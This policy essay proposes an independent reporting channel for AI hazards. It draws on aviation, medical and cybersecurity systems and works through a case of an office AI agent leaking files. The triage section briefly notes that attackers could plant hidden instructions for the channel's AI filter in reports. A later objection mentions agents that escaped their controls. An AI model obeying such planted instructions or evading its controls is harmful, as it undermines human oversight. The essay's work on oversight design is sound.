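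In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA. Governments and standards bodies could only observe. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he reported it to NASA because the agency had neither a commercial stake nor the power to punish him. A researcher with a complaint about a member of the alliance could not count on the exchange to be neutral in this way.

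A university or independent nonprofit is probably the best host, if it has a legal charter and secure funding. CERT/CC is the obvious candidate in the United States because it already has contacts at the main developers and a sister team for AI, and expanding it should cost less than building a new organisation. It would have to accept hazards that are not security flaws, such as the missing allergies, and hire many more analysts. Its dependence on the US government would worry some foreign reporters, who might prefer a partner organisation in their own country.

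Whoever runs the channel should also forward reports that belong elsewhere. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, so a caller doesn't need to know which agency is responsible. American cybersecurity reporting is instead split among agencies. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 incident reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 federal agencies.

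### Who may report

Anyone should be able to report, because no group sees every hazard. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%.

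Most users won't come to the channel first. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. For AI, the deployer is the equivalent of the shop, so the channel should make it easy for deployers to forward what customers tell them, as airlines forward their pilots' reports to NASA.

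MedWatch's separate forms for professionals and consumers are also worth copying. A security researcher can supply logs and version numbers, but the hospital pharmacist should only have to name the product, describe what happened and when, and leave contact details. An analyst can ask for the rest if the report looks important. Making reporting this easy will attract complaints about ordinary bad service, which staff will have to read.

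*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes that AI incidents be reported to an independent body and that some reports be mandatory. A duty to report makes sense for developers, who hold the records, but little sense for an outsider who comes across a hazard by chance and may not recognise it.

### Why aviation's bargain does not transfer

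A pilot who reports misreading a clearance to NASA is usually admitting a mistake that the FAA could punish. Because the FAA controls the punishment, it doesn't need anyone else's consent to promise not to punish pilots who report.

A researcher who finds that someone else's AI agent leaks files has often broken no rule, so there is no penalty to waive. The danger to people who report such flaws comes from companies and varies from person to person.

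| Reporter | What the reporter may fear | Who could remove the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | A lawsuit or a closed account | The developer or a legislature |
| Evaluator hired by the developer | Breach of a secrecy clause, no further work | The developer or a legislature |
| Deployer | Losing access to the model, lawsuits from its own customers | The developer for access, a legislature for lawsuits |
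| Cloud provider | Breach of its customer's confidence | The customer or a legislature |
| Victim | Publicity about weak security | The channel, by keeping the name secret |
| Developer reporting on itself | Fines, prosecution and lawsuits | Regulators, prosecutors and a legislature |

Only the developer in the last row is in a position much like the pilot's, and immunity may be a weaker incentive for the developer. A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report. A pilot who stays silent may get caught anyway, so the waiver is valuable. A developer may have the only records of what its agents did, and if it expects nobody else to notice, it gains little from a promise of leniency. A working channel for outsiders would raise the chance of discovery, and so might make developers more willing to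 report on themselves.

Voluntary promises by each company would leave gaps. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined the close-call system by 2022, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. They also point out that AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, and that the AI industry has almost no unions of the kind that helped to negotiate aviation's company programmes. A legislature could instead set a minimum for everyone:

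- No contract may forbid a good-faith report to the channel.
- No company may close an account or end a contract because of such a report.
- A company that sues must show that the reporter broke the conditions.

The conditions could be short. Researchers would use test accounts, stop if they reached a real person's data, demand no payment for silence, and keep dangerous methods private until an agreed date. These conditions are easier to apply than a general test of good faith, which leaves careful researchers unsure whether they meet it.

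Such a law would help researchers more than evaluators. An evaluation firm that gets no more contracts after reporting a hazard can rarely prove why, and anonymity won't protect it if it was the only firm to run the test. The best remedy is probably a standard clause in every evaluation contract that lets the firm report serious hazards without the developer's permission. A firm that used the clause might still lose work, but it wouldn't look disloyal for having demanded the clause, since every contract would already include it.

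Pilots also benefit from reporting, and outside finders need a reason to file a report. The channel can give them a dated receipt as proof that they found the flaw, handle correspondence with the affected companies, and tell them what happened to their report. Paying finders would attract more reports, including many bad ones.

### Candour and the courts

To prevent a repeat, engineers need to know exactly why a system failed, but a written analysis of the cause can also help a plaintiff prove that the design was defective. American courts increasingly apply product liability law to AI, and a new European directive expressly treats software as a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarises a paper in which Celone and colleagues argue that companies respond to this legal risk by writing fewer analyses, which deprives their own engineers and directors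 of the information.

There is some evidence that the risk of litigation discourages reporting and record-keeping. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though the survey did not measure actual reporting. They also cite research finding that firms that fear lawsuits after a security breach may deliberately keep fewer records.

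People harmed by a product have a strong objection to a legal privilege for safety reports. They rarely have access to the company's systems, so its own documents may be the only way to show what it knew. Manufacturers have also used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public, and the privilege could give them another way to do it. Exposure can also improve behaviour. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Closing that loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by a further 13.1%.

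The dispute depends partly on whether a company would write the analysis without protection. If it would, protection only deprives victims of evidence. Otherwise, victims lose nothing and everyone else gains an explanation. Nobody has measured this for AI developers, and the answer probably varies by company.

Celone and colleagues suggest separating records that a system generates automatically from investigations that lawyers direct. A trigger fixed in advance would decide when an incident moves to the lawyers, and safety findings would still reach the engineers. They also want legislation to shield companies from liability related to reporting incidents. A narrower shield would follow the aviation regulation, which protects the report but not the event:

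- Courts could still obtain logs, model versions, internal messages and anything else that existed before the report.
- They could also learn what hazard an outsider had reported and when the developer received the warning, but not the outsider's name.
- Nobody could use the analysis that a developer wrote for the channel as evidence against it.

An outsider's report needs less of this protection than a developer's confession, because the outsider is usually not admitting anything. A deployer such as the hospital is an exception, because its report might reveal that its own staff had failed to check the notes. The protection should cover that admission too. Even this narrow protection would make lawsuits more expensive, since a plaintiff would have to pay experts to reconstruct from logs what the developer had already explained in plain words.

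A company deciding how candid to be in a report needs to know that its legal protection will still exist if somebody sues, but the US government has not settled how long that protection will last. In November, its AI task force urged limiting companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, and an unnamed official said the limit could last longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

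### What to keep secret and for how long

For most AI flaws, the channel could publish in stages, because publishing everything at once may help attackers and publishing nothing leaves users exposed. It would begin with the danger and any precaution users can take, then add the products and test results, and release the exact method last. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce an event and for courts.

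Accascina's rule is "reports confidential, lessons public", with limited exceptions that expire and are open to outside review. The company concerned could correct mistakes and point to specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe, because a company can easily come to treat embarrassing information as unsafe to publish. Anyone extending an exception should therefore state what an attacker could do with the information and set a fixed end date.

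A report of a hazard like the missing allergies may contain nothing that must stay secret except the patients' identities. The channel should also avoid keeping material it does not need, such as real passwords or private files, because any central collection may leak.

### Making a developer answer

NASA's alerts often get no reply, and CERT/CC's notice about chatbot safeguards lists most vendors' status as unknown. The railway system, by contrast, requires managers to tell the review team what they plan to do about each proposal.

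A law could require developers to respond to reports from an AI channel without giving the channel the power to order a repair. It could give them seven days to state whether they had reproduced the flaw, in how many runs and on which versions, what they would do, and by when. "No change" would be an acceptable answer if the developer explained it. Retraining a model can make it worse at other tasks, and a coordinator is in no position to decide whether to retrain.

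The questions need to be precise. According to Wei and Heim, when it was unclear which defect documents car manufacturers had to give the American road safety regulator, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and sent confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars over the problems the regulator had identified.

A duty to answer reports also needs a consequence for companies that ignore it. The White House task force's October order to report incidents named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The channel could publish the fact that a company had not answered and, after 30 days, refer the case to a regulator without naming the reporter. Reporters would still deal only with a body that cannot punish them. Developers might come to resent the channel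 for referring cases to the regulator, but most of its reports would come from other people, so it would depend on developers' goodwill much less than NASA depends on pilots'.

### Who pays

Funding has caused problems in several of the older systems. NASA's aviation reporting system had flat funding for two decades, CERT/CC gave early warnings to paying members, and the CVE catalogue nearly lost its only sponsor.

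A levy on large AI developers would avoid some of this if a law fixed the formula and a public treasury collected the money. Companies then could not threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome notice. The channel would also need a multi-year budget, so that neither a minister nor a new administration could quietly close it during a dispute. Developers might pass the cost on to customers, but the staffing estimate below suggests it would be small for companies of their size.

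### One report from day 0 to publication

Suppose university researchers test an office product whose AI agent reads email, finds documents and sends them. The test uses invented people and files. In 7 of 50 runs, the agent sends a private file to the wrong person. The product runs on developer A's model, so the researchers repeat the test with models from developers B, C and D.

| Model | Leaks in 50 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
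|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 14% | 7–26% |
| B | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| C | 2 | 4% | 1–13% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones when failures are rare. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This assumes the runs are independent. It also describes only the university's test, so the rates in ordinary offices will be lower if the researchers chose unusually confusing names and files.

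Model D may still leak, even though it had no leaks in 50 runs. When there are no failures, the upper limit reduces to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 3.84/53.84, or about 7%. A model that leaks in 2% of runs would have a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a leak. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a leak. The results also don't show that B is safer than A, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

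The channel might handle the report like this.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The university sends its logs, model versions and counts, and gets a dated receipt | The channel |
| 1 | An analyst reads the report and marks it urgent | |
| 2 | The analyst runs the product 20 times and sees 3 leaks | |
| 3 | The channel sends everyone the same account without naming the university | The product's seller and developers A, B, C and D |
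| 5 | The seller makes the agent ask for approval before sending a file | The seller's customers |
| 10 | Written answers are due, and developers warn other firms whose agents can send files | Other deployers |
| 14 | The channel publishes the danger and the precaution | The public and governments |
| 45 | It publishes the results, the companies' answers and any retests | The public and governments |
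| 90 | It publishes the exact test | The public and governments |

The analyst can confirm the flaw quickly because it is common. If the true rate were 14%, 20 runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time. A rarer flaw would take much longer to confirm, and the channel should not make the university wait for hundreds of runs.

On day 3, the seller gets the message at the same time as the developers. The seller cannot retrain the model, but it can stop the agent from sending files without approval. It also has to search its records for real leaks, since it may have a legal duty to notify the people affected if it finds any. Developer D also hears that day, with a note that its result was clean but inconclusive.

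Suppose that by day 10 A and B have both reproduced the flaw. C reports no leaks in 20 runs. A model that leaks 4% of the time would produce that result 44% of the time, so the channel asks C for 200 runs, which would almost certainly reveal a flaw that common. D has found 3 leaks in 400 runs, a rate of 0.75%. A model with that rate would pass a 50-run test more than two-thirds of the time, but if it handled 10,000 such tasks a day, it would send about 75 files a day to the wrong people.

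The warning on day 14 doesn't have to wait for new models. It says that agents may send files to the wrong person and advises customers to require approval, which they can do the same morning. It also gives attackers little information. If A objects that the warning will cost it sales, the channel can correct any factual error but should still publish.

By day 45, A has changed its model, and the university finds 2 leaks in 400 runs, or 0.5%, with a confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.8%. In its notice, the channel can therefore report a large improvement, but not that the problem is gone. C may ask for more time to finish its own change. The channel can withhold the exact test until day 90, but it publishes C's results along with everyone else's. If releasing the test would make it easy to steal files, the channel could withhold it for longer, setting a new date and giving its reason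 publicly.

### How many analysts it would need

NASA now receives more than 10,000 aviation reports in a typical month. If an AI channel received 10,000 and an analyst spent 20 minutes on each, reading them would take

10,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 hours.

The channel would need about 24 analysts if each has 140 working hours a month after holidays, training and meetings. NASA's system had 28 full-time and part-time staff in 2018, when it received somewhat fewer reports than this channel would, which suggests that the estimate is realistic for reading reports.

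It is far too low for coordination. Suppose 2% of the reports, or 200 a month, need the treatment that the university's report received, at 40 hours each. That adds 8,000 hours of work a month, enough for 57 people. A channel with 81 staff, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, would cost about $16 million a year. The 40 hours is a guess, and a case involving many companies could take several times as long. But the channel would clearly spend more on the few reports it pursued than on reading the rest, so a budget based on the number of reports would be badly wrong.

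AI could also multiply the number of reports, because anyone can ask a model to search for flaws and write them up, as software maintainers have found. If 100,000 reports arrived each month, reading them alone would take 33,333 hours a month and about 240 analysts. Some of the extra reports would be valuable, so the channel could not refuse all machine-written reports.

### What automated triage could miss

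Software can help by grouping reports of the same problem. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) studies how to match new reports with incidents already in the AI Incident Database. If 3,000 people report the same leak, one analyst can read a few of the accounts and handle all the reports as a single case. The channel should still count all 3,000 to show how many people noticed the problem. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether repeated failures are one incident or many. Merging reports can also conceal a lot of information, as the FDA's hidden stapler reports show.

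Software could also decide which reports a person reads. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 monthly reports concern serious hazards. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly passes 5% of the others would send analysts

950 + 4,950 = 5,900 reports.

Reading only the reports that pass the filter would take 14 people instead of 240, but the filter would reject 50 serious reports every month. If analysts checked a random 2% of the rejected reports, they would read another 1,882 a month and find, on average, one of the 50. Over several months, such checks can show how often the filter rejects serious reports, but they would miss most of them.

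A filter that learns from past reports works best on familiar problems, so it would also be more likely to miss reports of new ones, which the channel exists partly to find. It might have missed NASA's dozen reports of glare from a solar plant. It might rank the pharmacist's few plain sentences below a fluent report that a model had invented.

Attackers could hide instructions to the channel's AI filter in a report, or send thousands of variations to find out what it ignores. A filter built on developer A's model would judge complaints about developer A, and might have the same flaw as the product. The channel would also have to keep confidential reports off developers' servers.

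Several precautions would reduce these risks at modest cost. The filter could rank reports for review without closing any case. Reports that mention injury or an agent still active on someone's network could go straight to a person. Reporters could appeal a rejection, and the channel could limit how many reports one account may send in a day. This limit works poorly with anonymous reports, because someone flooding the channel can keep opening new accounts. When overwhelmed, the channel might have to handle anonymous reports more slowly.

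### Three objections

Existing bodies might already be enough, and adding another could make the confusion worse. Developers have begun to disclose more, and Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to contact GitHub when it needed to. CERT/CC might well accept the university's report, since leaking private files is close to an ordinary security failure.

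This is a good argument against creating a new institution, but a weak one against giving an existing body the missing duties. The accord commits its signatories to check their own systems, but it is not legally binding and gives the pharmacist nowhere to send a report. CERT/CC lacks the staff and the remit for the allergy case, California's emergency office does not have to reply, and ECRI cannot require the three suppliers to answer. Expanding CERT/CC and letting the others forward cases to it would fill much of the gap without adding another reporting form.

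Companies could also use the channel to escape liability. A developer that expected a lawsuit might report everything it had done wrong and then claim that no court could examine the report. The reader who replied to Accascina doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after so many agents had escaped their controls.

The narrow shield would prevent the simplest version of this, because sending an existing document to the channel would not protect it. The shield could also exclude deliberate concealment and reports that a company filed only after someone else exposed the problem. Lawyers would still test the boundary between an old record and a new analysis. If a legislature could not agree on that boundary, it could open the channel without any shield for developers, because the protection that outside finders need from companies does not depend on protecting companies in court.

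Governments might use the channel to hide bad news, since they fund most of the likely hosts and are also customers of AI companies. NASA set a precedent when it withheld the results of a survey of pilots. An intelligence agency that learned of an unrepaired flaw might also prefer to exploit the flaw rather than have it fixed.

The best defence is to leave reporters free to publish, as CERT/CC does. A government that delayed a notice would then risk the university publishing it anyway, along with the dated receipt. The channel could also publish a running list of case numbers, dates and extensions, without details, so that outsiders could see when a case had stalled. A partner in another country could hold a copy of each report if the reporter agreed. A government could still classify the material and threaten the researcher with prosecution, but it could not do so without the researcher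 knowing.
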